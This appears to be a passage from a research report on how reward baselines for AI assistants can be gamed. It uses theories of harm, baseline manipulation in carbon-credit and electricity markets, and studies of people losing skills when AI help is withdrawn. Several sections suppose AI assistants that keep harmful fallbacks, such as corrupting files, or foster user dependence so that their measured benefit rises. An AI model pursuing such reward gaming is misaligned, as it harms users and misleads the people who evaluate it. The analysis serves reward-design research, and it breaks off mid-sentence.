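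Even a threat that is never carried out must be believable. If talks broke down, the first party would rather walk away with 2 than carry out its threat and get 0, so the second party might expect it to back down. Nash dealt with this by assuming that the parties bind themselves to their threats before they bargain. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick, points out that in real life a successful bluff can have the same effect.

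Unlike Nash's bargainers, an AI that is rewarded for benefit does not have to convince the person it helps, because the credit comes from whoever calculates the score. The user might have no idea that the AI would have done damage. If the designer works out the comparison by running the AI in a simulation where it cannot help, the AI's behaviour there directly determines the comparison.

The reason for a disposition also matters. The handout discusses Nozick's example of an employer who announces that the business will close if its workers vote for a union. The employer is giving a warning if he would prefer to close after such a vote and says so only to inform the workers, but making a threat if he would rather stay open and commits to closing to influence the vote. The workers face the same fallback either way, but Nozick's distinction depends on whether the employer adopted the plan partly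 to make the alternative worse. Training could produce something closer to the threat without anyone intending it, if developers repeatedly kept the versions of an assistant that scored well because their fallback was bad.

### Credit for not having done worse

People sometimes openly ask for credit for not having done something worse. Suppose a manager with a violent temper shouts at an employee for ten minutes, then says he has made progress because a year ago he would have thrown a chair. That may be true. If he would have thrown a chair today had he not shouted, then on the counterfactual comparative account the shouting benefited the employee. By the same account, a calm manager who shouted just as loudly would have harmed her, because he would otherwise have said nothing.

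Norcross (2005) argued in *Harming In Context* that claims about harm depend on a comparison that the context supplies. As Eggleston describes the position in *Some Acts Really Harm*, we can say that an act leaves a person worse off than one alternative and better off than another, but not simply that it harms them. The manager's shouting was better for the employee than a thrown chair but worse than a quiet conversation, and his boast is misleading because he mentions only the first comparison.

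On this approach, there is no need to argue over whether the slave owner "really" benefits the slave. Sparing the slave in return for a service is better for the slave than beating him and worse than sparing him unconditionally. But the approach leaves open which alternative a listener should care about, and a speaker may be able to choose a flattering one. Eggleston rejects the approach and defends the standard account, on which some acts harm people even if no alternative is named. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that Eggleston's account has some of the same problems. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that appealing to context does not rescue the counterfactual account either.

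People discussing whether someone helped can leave several comparisons open, but a reward has to be a single number, so the designer must choose what the agent would otherwise have done before training begins. The designer cannot rely on anyone to notice later that the agent was getting credit merely for not doing something harmful, such as throwing a chair.

### What the agent's own dispositions can move

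The designer could compare the outcome with what would happen if the agent were absent, with what would happen if it took its next-best action, or with what the person is entitled to. Suppose the worker who produces 10 units a day alone and 15 with help has a contract with the supplier that promises enough help to produce 12. Two assistants each help every day. If they did not help, one would do nothing and the other would corrupt the worker's files, reducing output to 2 units.

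| What the assistant would otherwise do | Actual output | Score against its absence (10) | Score against its own alternative | Score against the entitlement (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Corrupt the files | 15 | 5 | 13 | 3 |

Only the score measured against what the assistant would otherwise do distinguishes the two assistants, and it gives the dangerous one the higher score. The second assistant could even do poor work and still score higher. If its help left the worker with just 8 units, fewer than they produce alone, it would score 6, compared with the harmless assistant's 5.

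A developer could set up this comparison by accident, for example by scoring each reply on how much more it helps the user than the reply the assistant ranked second. An assistant whose second choice was always very unhelpful would score well, even though users would never see that reply. Comparing each reply with the most helpful alternative available, whether or not the assistant would have chosen it, removes the reward for having a bad second choice. The assistant could then lower the comparison only by getting rid of good options beforehand.

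Averaging over the agent's possible actions, as Foerster and colleagues did with their StarCraft units, is safer than it may appear. They weighted each action by how likely the agent was to take it, so sabotage that never happens has no effect on the average. If an assistant helps on nine days out of ten, producing 15 units each day, and corrupts the files on the tenth, producing 2, the average is 13.7. Its reward is 1.3 on each day of help and −11.7 on the day of sabotage, which adds up to zero, the same total as for an assistant that always helps. The learner can use the average to find actions that are better than its usual conduct, but it cannot gain credit by making its usual conduct worse.

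The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed something close to comparing with the agent's absence. Another handout in the same series, *Coercion* (2026), calls this the "subtraction baseline", meaning what would have happened if the person making the proposal had never intervened. On this baseline, a shopkeeper who raises prices is only making a poorer offer, since customers are no worse off than if there were no shop. But the result depends on what we subtract. If we remove only the slave owner's proposal, the slave gets his usual beating, so the proposal is an offer. If we remove the owner, nobody beats the slave, so the proposal is a threat.

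The same choice arises in comparing an assistant's help with what would happen if nobody had ever deployed it or if someone switched it off. The assistant's dispositions can affect only the second comparison, for example if it would lock the files when switched off. Frankfurt counted refusing to provide something as a threat when the recipient needs it, cannot readily get it elsewhere and faces an unfair price for it. An agent that fosters dependence creates the first two conditions.

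An entitlement does not change with the agent's dispositions, provided that someone else sets it and does not lower it as people get used to less. Zimmerman's objection still applies if a company uses the resulting score as evidence that its product treats people fairly, because the company had to decide what was fair before it could calculate the score. But using an entitlement to reward one worker's assistant requires much less moral agreement, because the same behaviour scores best whether the contract promises 12 units or 8. The exact level matters when the company uses the score to decide which customers to serve or whether to offer the assistant at all.

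## Carbon credits and electricity payments: firms that inflated their own baselines

The threats and staged rescues described so far come from thought experiments, proofs and small simulations. In carbon and electricity markets, real firms have earned money for improving on a baseline they could influence. These baselines measure pollution or electricity use, so a higher baseline is a worse comparison world, and raising it pays whenever it adds more to the measured improvement than it costs.

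### A waste gas worth more than the product

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, industrialised countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, that a project kept out of the air. Some of the most profitable projects were at factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Making it also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Plants in developing countries had generally released this gas, so releasing it was the baseline, and a plant earned credits by burning it instead.

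Destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At €10 a credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 would bring in €117,000 and cost less than €11,700. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch estimated in *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) that plants earned up to five times as much profit from credits as from refrigerant. Just 19 projects received more than 540 million credits, about a third of all the CDM had issued.

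The researcher Michael Wara objected early on that this was a poor use of money. Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) reported that rich countries had spent billions of dollars on the credits, although upgrading a factory cost only a couple of million. Overpaying for a real reduction still helps the climate, but a plant could also make more waste to burn, much as the textbook's cleaning robot could dump dirt to collect it.

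### A cap that became a target

The CDM's rules included limits meant to prevent this. They allowed credits for waste only up to 3% of a plant's refrigerant output, or its historical waste rate if that was lower. They also capped the refrigerant output that counted at the plant's highest annual level in a reference period ending in 2004.

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, all within its output limit, and has a historical waste rate of 3%. Its operators can change the rate by running the process more or less carefully. The last column replaces the plant's own limit with a benchmark rate that is the same for every plant, set here at 1%.

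| Waste rate | HFC-23 produced and burned | Credits with a 3% cap | Credits with a 1% benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 tonnes | 1.17 million | 1.17 million |
| 3% | 300 tonnes | 3.51 million | 1.17 million |
| 4% | 400 tonnes | 3.51 million | 1.17 million |

The cap removes the reward for exceeding 3%, but below that level the plant still earns money for every extra tonne of waste. At €10 per credit, running at 3% instead of 1% brings in another €23.4 million a year.

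Real plants behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from the registered projects and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, responded to a defence of the scheme by the World Bank, which had invested in the credits. EIA (2010) reported that several plants' yearly refrigerant output matched the amount eligible for credits, whereas it had been lower or more variable before crediting began. Weak demand for refrigerant would not easily explain totals that matched the limit year after year, though it could explain a low total in one year.

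The evidence came from the projects' own monitoring data, which Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, analysed before asking the UN to revise the method. A UN panel confirmed that the method had major loopholes, and the CDM's board suspended it in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011). The World Bank defended the method and, by EIA's account, dismissed the evidence of abuse. Calel (2011) observes in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: A comment* that the safeguards aimed mainly to establish a realistic baseline. But even a baseline that is realistic when a project starts can give the plant a reason to produce up to it.

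A later study, reported by Carbon Pulse, partly defended the scheme. It found that some projects had received too many credits after raising their output from 2001 to 2004, the years used to set their baselines, while others had received too few. The two errors may have cancelled out across all the projects. This matters for the total effect on the climate, but it doesn't show that individual plants ignored the incentive. The study also points to a weakness in limits based on past output. A plant that expects such a limit can raise its output before the reference period ends, although output may also grow for ordinary reasons.

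Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23 emissions. As the table shows, a plant gains nothing by producing waste above such a benchmark. It may still gain by making more refrigerant, so the limit on output remains necessary. Because the plant earns nothing for burning waste above the benchmark, it might release that waste unless the rules forbid this or deduct the released amount from its credits.

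In a June 2011 regulation, the European Union barred HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system starting in 2013. Companies could still use existing credits to cover their 2012 emissions.

### What Russian plants did without the limits

A second Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, credited projects in countries that had their own emission targets. Three projects in Russia destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. In 2011 the projects removed safeguards from their project documents and increased their production of waste gas, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*.

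Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that all the Russian projects of this kind raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn credits. At two or more plants, output of the main product did not rise to match (*Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities*, Physics Today, 2015). Higher demand for the product should have raised both.

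The timing and the number of projects make this stronger evidence than a single suspicious plant would be, but they don't prove what the managers intended. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* quotes Kollmuss as saying that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts.

Joint Implementation's problems went well beyond waste gas. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimated that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Many of these credits were presumably for reductions that would have happened anyway, which a firm can sell without altering its baseline.

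### Five days at a paper mill

Electricity cases show in more detail how firms planned such schemes, because regulators could demand documents and question staff. In a demand response programme, a grid operator pays users to draw less electricity when supplies are tight. The operator can't observe what a factory would otherwise have used, so it estimates this from past use.

ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, started one such programme in 2005. It calculated a new participant's baseline from the electricity the site drew from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on its first five working days. Participants could then offer reductions for the following day at a minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. When the operator accepted an offer, it paid for the gap between the baseline and actual use.

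The operator updated the baseline with new meter readings, but left out any day on which it had accepted an offer. This protected honest participants, because a factory that really cut its use would otherwise have lowered its own baseline and lost future payments, much as teaching counts against an assistant under a withdrawal comparison. But market prices were almost always above $50, so a factory that made the minimum offer every day would have it accepted almost every time and could keep its first five days as its baseline indefinitely.

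Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, inflated its baseline in 2007. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, set out the facts in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). The mill used about 95 megawatts when fully operational and normally got nearly all of it from its own generator. Richard Silkman, a consultant at Competitive Energy Services, proposed that the mill turn the generator down while the grid operator was measuring the baseline.

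On the five days in July, the mill cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought replacement electricity. Its draw from the grid jumped to between 30 and 45 megawatts just before 7 a.m. and fell to between 5 and 10 just after 6 p.m. Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on the extra electricity and recover the money within a week.

The mill then went back to running its generator as usual and offered reductions nearly every working day for six months. It never reduced its consumption in response to an accepted offer. The operator paid $3.34 million, which it recovered from New England's electricity customers. Rumford's share was $2.84 million, almost 24 times what it had expected to spend.

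The operator's market monitors referred the matter to FERC, which opened an investigation in March 2008. The mill ran around the clock at a fairly steady load, so a sharp rise at 7 a.m. and a sharp fall at 6 p.m. would have looked odd in its meter readings. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Rumford had committed fraud by misrepresenting its normal electricity use and its willingness to reduce that use.

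Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the fraud. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million. But because the company was in bankruptcy, FERC accepted $3.04 million to settle both, which left an effective penalty of $200,000.

Before enrolling, Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked the consultancy whether the plan was legitimate, and it assured them that it was. According to the Sun Journal, the consultancy maintained that it had broken no rules and that the programme had a design flaw. It also pointed out, according to Turkel, that FERC had settled with Rumford without having to prove its case in court. FERC pursued the consultancy separately. In a 2020 settlement, listed among FERC's penalties, the consultancy agreed to pay $708,159 and gave back its $166,841 in fees, and Silkman agreed to pay $600,000.

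### A dispute over what counts as normal

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, another Maine mill, used the same method on a smaller scale in the same month. It normally drew about 16 megawatts from the grid. During the measured hours of its five baseline days, it turned one generator down by 3 megawatts and drew 19. The extra electricity cost about $10,000. The operator paid $5,015 for the mill's first day in the programme and $445,901 in total, of which Lincoln received $379,016.

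Lincoln also confirmed with Constellation, the company that had enrolled it, that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. But the operator did not accept Lincoln's offers on seven days, mostly because Lincoln had missed the deadline, and by the end the baseline had fallen from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts.

Unlike Rumford, Lincoln contested the case at length, and FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) answers its arguments. Lincoln said that nobody had explained how a site with its own generator should set a baseline, and that no rule prohibited what it did. FERC replied that a participant only had to operate as it routinely would, and that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule. Lincoln also said the generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operations, but FERC's staff found only five outages in about sixteen months that were unrelated to mill downtime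 or scheduled repairs.

Lincoln argued that its generator was already a form of demand response, and that turning it down had shown the operator how much the mill would draw from the grid without that help. The dispute resembles the one over what "doing nothing" means for an AI agent. Lincoln used a baseline in which the mill generated less electricity, while FERC used one in which the mill ran as usual.

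FERC's comparison fits the purpose of the programme better, because paying for electricity that the mill would have generated anyway does not further reduce demand on the grid. Lincoln also turned the generator down only during the hours that counted towards the baseline, which fits poorly with its own explanation.

FERC ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and give back its $379,016. When Lincoln did not pay, FERC took it to court. The company then went bankrupt, and FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) turned both sums into claims on its remaining assets, with the penalty ranked behind other debts. FERC acknowledged that Lincoln probably could not pay in full.

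### The lights at Camden Yards

A shorter baseline period can be even easier to manipulate if participants know when it will begin. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Maryland, paid some electricity users for promising to cut their demand in emergencies. One of its measurement methods compared a user's demand during an emergency with that user's demand in the hours before and after. Participants received one or two hours' notice.

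The Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore, took part through a company called Enerwise. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) in the Enerwise case describes testimony from stadium staff that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to switch on everything they could before an event. That August, staff switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then powered it all down 15 minutes before a test began.

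They also increased demand before three real emergencies in 2010. On 24 September, people in Baltimore noticed that the stadium lights were on although the Orioles had no game, and told PJM. PJM then refused to use the same-day comparison for any of the three emergencies. Measured by another method, the stadium had still made the 4.3-megawatt reduction it had promised.

The lights earned nobody any extra money, because PJM caught the 2010 cases before paying, and in the 2009 test Enerwise's Baltimore customers had together reduced demand by more than required even without the lights. The $20,726 in unjust profit that FERC identified came instead from reductions Enerwise had promised that required two backup generators to run together, although it knew they might cut out. For the test, Enerwise sent an engineer to bypass a sensor so that the generators would keep running.

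Enerwise agreed to a $780,000 penalty, gave back the profit and promised to spend $500,000 on better metering and automatic controls. It accepted the facts without admitting or denying a violation. Nobody profited from the lights, but they increased the stadium's electricity use just as the grid was approaching an emergency.

### How baseline rules have changed

ISO New England's first fix, in February 2008, was to raise the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour, which it did within days. It would then accept offers less often, so ordinary days would update the baseline. This made it harder to keep a baseline frozen, but a participant could still inflate its baseline during the first five days. The operator said that changing the baseline method could take from several months to more than a year. The programme ended in 2012.

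For households without meters that record hourly use, PJM used to estimate savings with a fixed calculation based on historical data. It now requires companies to measure a representative sample of customers who have such meters, which it considers more accurate (FERC, 2026). A household has little reason to run its appliances before an event if its own use barely changes the sample's average. A company that could direct all the sampled households would still have the same opportunity as Enerwise.

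Better measurement has not ended disputes about whether payments led to any change. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million, according to FERC's list of penalties. It found that they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that did not reduce energy use. The finding was not about whether the companies had raised a baseline.

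The Paris Agreement's new crediting scheme, the Article 6.4 mechanism, has stricter rules than the CDM. Countries agreed in 2021 that its baselines must be below business-as-usual emissions. A method for calculating credits must base the baseline on the best available technology that is affordable and environmentally sound, on the average emissions of the best-performing comparable activities, or on actual or historical emissions adjusted downwards. In 2025, the mechanism's supervisory body added a standard that requires baselines to become stricter over time.

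These approaches protect against manipulation to different degrees. A plant has little influence over a baseline set by the best available technology. It can affect an average that includes it, and the effect is larger in a small industry where every plant has the same incentive. A baseline set by the plant's own historical emissions is the easiest to manipulate. If the adjustment lowers historical emissions by 10%, a plant that emits an extra 100 tonnes in the reference period still raises its baseline by 90 tonnes. The adjustment gives the plant fewer credits but barely weakens its incentive to inflate the record. That incentive is absent only if the reference period ended before the plant knew about the rule.

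### From firms to AI systems

The firms in the electricity cases understood the rules and planned around them. Silkman designed Rumford's scheme before the mill enrolled, and Lincoln confirmed that the freeze would work. An AI system could learn to manipulate its baseline without reading the rules, but only if its training exposed it to the reward for doing so, as Krueger and colleagues found with their simulated learners. Rumford paid to inflate its baseline for five days and profited from it over six months. A learner trained on one day at a time would have experienced the cost of turning down the generator but not the later payments.

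FERC's cases can't be used to estimate what share of participants inflated their baselines, because they began with suspicious conduct. The Russian study covered all three projects of their kind, and all three increased their waste. That is strong evidence about plants with large rewards and weak oversight, but three projects are too few to predict how often an AI system would find and use a similar opportunity.

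Outsiders discovered these schemes through meter readings, monitoring data and, in Baltimore, lights that anyone could see. A person's ability to work without an assistant leaves no such record unless someone tests it. Similar manipulation by an AI system could therefore be harder to detect, even if it were less common.

The evidence applies most directly to companies that sell AI systems, because people there would make the same kinds of decisions as Rumford's managers. Suppose a vendor charges a client for each hour its assistant saves, and chooses when to measure how long the work takes without it. The vendor could schedule that measurement for a week when the client's usual software is down. The assistant would then appear to save more time, even if its training had never rewarded it for affecting the baseline.

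## Skills lost while using AI assistance

The mill in Maine had to turn down a generator to inflate its baseline. An AI assistant may not need to do anything comparable, because people could lose the ability to work without it simply by using it. That would widen the gap between their performance with the assistant and their performance after it is withdrawn, even if nobody intended it. Researchers have begun to measure such losses by testing people without AI after they have used it. The researchers did not reward a system for making people worse at working alone in any of the experiments below. The results can therefore show that performance without AI falls, but not that any system has learned to lower it.

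People may do worse without AI because they have lost a skill (which researchers call deskilling), never acquired it, or become less willing to try. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each solve 90% of a set of problems with an assistant and 60% without it. Ana used to solve 80% alone but has lost some of her skill. Ben has always solved 60% alone, but would have reached 80% if the assistant had not done his practice problems for him. Cara can still solve 80% of the problems she attempts, but she now skips a quarter of the set.

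| | Alone, before using AI | Alone now | Alone, had they never used AI | Score, withdrawal comparison | Score against earlier level | Score against never having used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: skill fell | 80% | 60% | 80% | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben: skill never formed | 60% | 60% | 80% | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Cara: gives up sooner | 80% | 60% | 80% | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The withdrawal comparison credits the assistant with 30 points in every case, although its true gain is 10. Measuring people beforehand corrects the score for Ana and Cara but not for Ben, because he did not start at a higher level. We would need to compare him with similar people who practised without the assistant to find out what he missed. Cara's loss may be the easiest to reverse, since she might only need a reason to keep trying.

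### Nineteen doctors in Poland

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The study used past records from four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen.

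The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without the software. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The centres belonged to a trial that randomly assigned days to AI or no AI, but Budzyń and colleagues compared earlier unaided examinations with later ones, and that comparison was not randomised. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

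The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. The adjustment could not correct for unrecorded characteristics, and the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Part of that fall may be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had three unusually good months will probably do less well in the next three.

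Detection of the most dangerous growths may not have fallen. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, but these growths were so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. This seems a more likely explanation of their results than forgetting, because the doctors they studied had an average of almost 28 years' experience and probably still knew what an adenoma looked like.

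### How the software's score would change

When the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Each hypothetical score in the table is the detection rate with the software minus the rate without it, assuming the rate with the software stayed at 25.3% throughout. These scores are calculations for this report and not findings of the study.

| Unaided performance from | With software | Without software | Score |
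|---|---|---|---|
| Before routine use | 25.3% | 28.4% | −3.1 points |
| After routine use | 25.3% | 22.4% | +2.9 points |

The score rises by 6 points and changes from a loss to a gain, although patients examined with the software are no better off. Nobody knows whether the aided rate was constant, because Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. If the aided rate had also fallen by 6 points, the score would not have changed. The data do not show that the software made care worse, because the difference between 25.3% and the original 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

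Budzyń and colleagues apply the same reasoning to earlier trials of such software. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI increased the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But if the doctors in a trial regularly use AI, their unaided examinations may be worse than ordinary care, and that decline may account for part of the apparent benefit. A trial that randomises only patients or days still has this problem because the same doctors perform both kinds of examination. A trial that assigned some doctors never to use the software would come closer to a fixed comparison.

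### After the software was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting decline in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors detected at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, and then without it again.

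| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain. But three of those who found the fewest growths performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, almost none of the increase remained. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the software and keep their higher rates, but they found neither lasting learning nor deskilling.

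They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary. A withdrawal comparison would still include this temporary deskilling, because it allows no time for skills to recover.

There are other possible explanations. The software did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The study also ignored growths smaller than 5 millimetres, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. And its result for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%.

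A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, and that doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. Those who found few did not improve significantly. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the software.

### Practice with the answers at hand

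If a student gets worse marks after using AI on new material, the AI may have prevented the student from learning it rather than caused the loss of an existing skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments on this kind of failure. In a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the work reduced the harm but did not remove it. Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who used AI for coursework had lasting losses in performance.

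Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a programming library, who did not yet have the skill and so could not lose it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, cite the study as evidence that chatbots can impair understanding and learning. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples.

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could ask it for the answer. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. A control group worked through all 15 without help. The second experiment repeated this with small changes, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results on the final three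 problems, when neither group had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, so more people who struggled with fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone without AI beforehand and used that test to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points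 to 6 but remained statistically significant.

Much of the gap could be learning that the AI group missed, as in Ben's case, since adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group spent that time practising and saw the correct solution after every mistake, while many in the AI group asked for answers. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice.

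### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues also interpret the skipped problems as a loss of persistence. The AI group skipped significantly more often in the first experiment and the reading experiment, but the difference in the second fractions experiment, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance.

Counting only the problems people attempted roughly separates willingness from ability. In the first experiment, the AI group attempted 80% of the final problems and solved 57%, or about 71% of those it attempted. The control group solved about 83% of those it attempted, so the gap is 12 percentage points among attempted problems, compared with 17 overall. In the second experiment, the gap falls from 6 points to about 4. Skipping seems to explain only part of the difference, and perhaps less than these figures suggest. People probably skip problems they would have got wrong, which raises their success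 rate on the rest, especially in the group that skips more.

Participants in these experiments also had unusually little to lose by skipping questions. Liu and colleagues told them that their pay did not depend on how many they answered correctly. A student taking an exam or a doctor treating a patient has more reason to continue.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI could reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect that pace, so that ordinary effort feels slow. They may also underestimate what they can do because they miss out on struggling with a problem and succeeding. The first process could reinforce itself, because each task handed to the AI makes the next one feel harder to do alone.

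How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This fits the idea that a tutor that gives hints does less damage, but participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89%, compared with the control group's 77%, even though both groups had worked unaided. Some of the variation in scores must therefore come from differences between the people who chose each way of working, or from chance.

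### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested people in three sessions held two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that presented evidence and tried to correct their mistakes, and then judged new items alone.

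Discussions with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But participants' accuracy on new items, tested straight after the discussions, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start of the study, almost entirely because they recognised fewer of the fake items. Accuracy at the beginning of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant.

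The measured loss therefore depends on when the researcher takes the AI away. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent or tired during a session and partly recovered before the next one. A company that tested its users without the AI right after they used its product would find a lower comparison, and so a larger apparent benefit, than one that waited two weeks.

The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so the decline might have happened anyway, for example because participants became bored. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, leaving 67.

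The figures also illustrate how a measured benefit can grow while people do worse. The discussions raised accuracy by 22.4 points in the first session and 26.1 in the last, an increase of 3.7. Over the same month, accuracy before the discussions fell by 6.8 points. Accuracy with the chatbot was therefore about 3 points lower at the end of the month than at the start, even though the chatbot appeared to be helping more. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but real changes of the same size would also increase the measured benefit while accuracy fell.

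Asking people whether they have lost a skill is not a reliable substitute for testing them. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of their 67 participants as having moved from scepticism to believing that the AI was teaching them, but unaided accuracy in the study did not improve. Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, some of whom said their abilities were declining. In the same survey, 74 users said they felt dependent on AI, but their scores on existing questionnaires did not indicate dependence. The survey did not test users' abilities, so it cannot show whether those abilities had declined.

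### How long a loss might last

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI and do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude that early research on AI does not establish that a decline persists after people stop using it. They discuss a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at recalling quotations immediately afterwards and showed less brain connectivity during the task, but neither result shows that the effect lasts.

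The Norwegian study followed doctors for months after the software was removed and found no loss. Most of the losses above appeared when people had only just stopped using AI or were still using it on other days. Quick recovery could explain this difference, but Barcaui's undergraduates seem not to have recovered, and the studies involved very different tasks and kinds of help. Recovery seems more likely for an experienced doctor who has become less attentive than for a student who never learned the material.

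Researchers who develop AI models have rarely studied whether people lose skills while using AI assistance. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, though their keyword search could have missed papers that used other terms. They suggest that researchers neglect such harms partly because the harms develop over many conversations, which makes them harder to identify than an offensive sentence or picture.

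### When losing a skill does no harm

People have always let some skills go when a tool made them unnecessary, and keeping a skill that one rarely needs takes time. Suppose a worker produces 15 units a day with an assistant. If she stops practising, she would produce only 6 on a day without it. If she spends part of each day practising, she produces 14 with the assistant and 10 without. Let p be the share of days on which the assistant is unavailable. Her average output is

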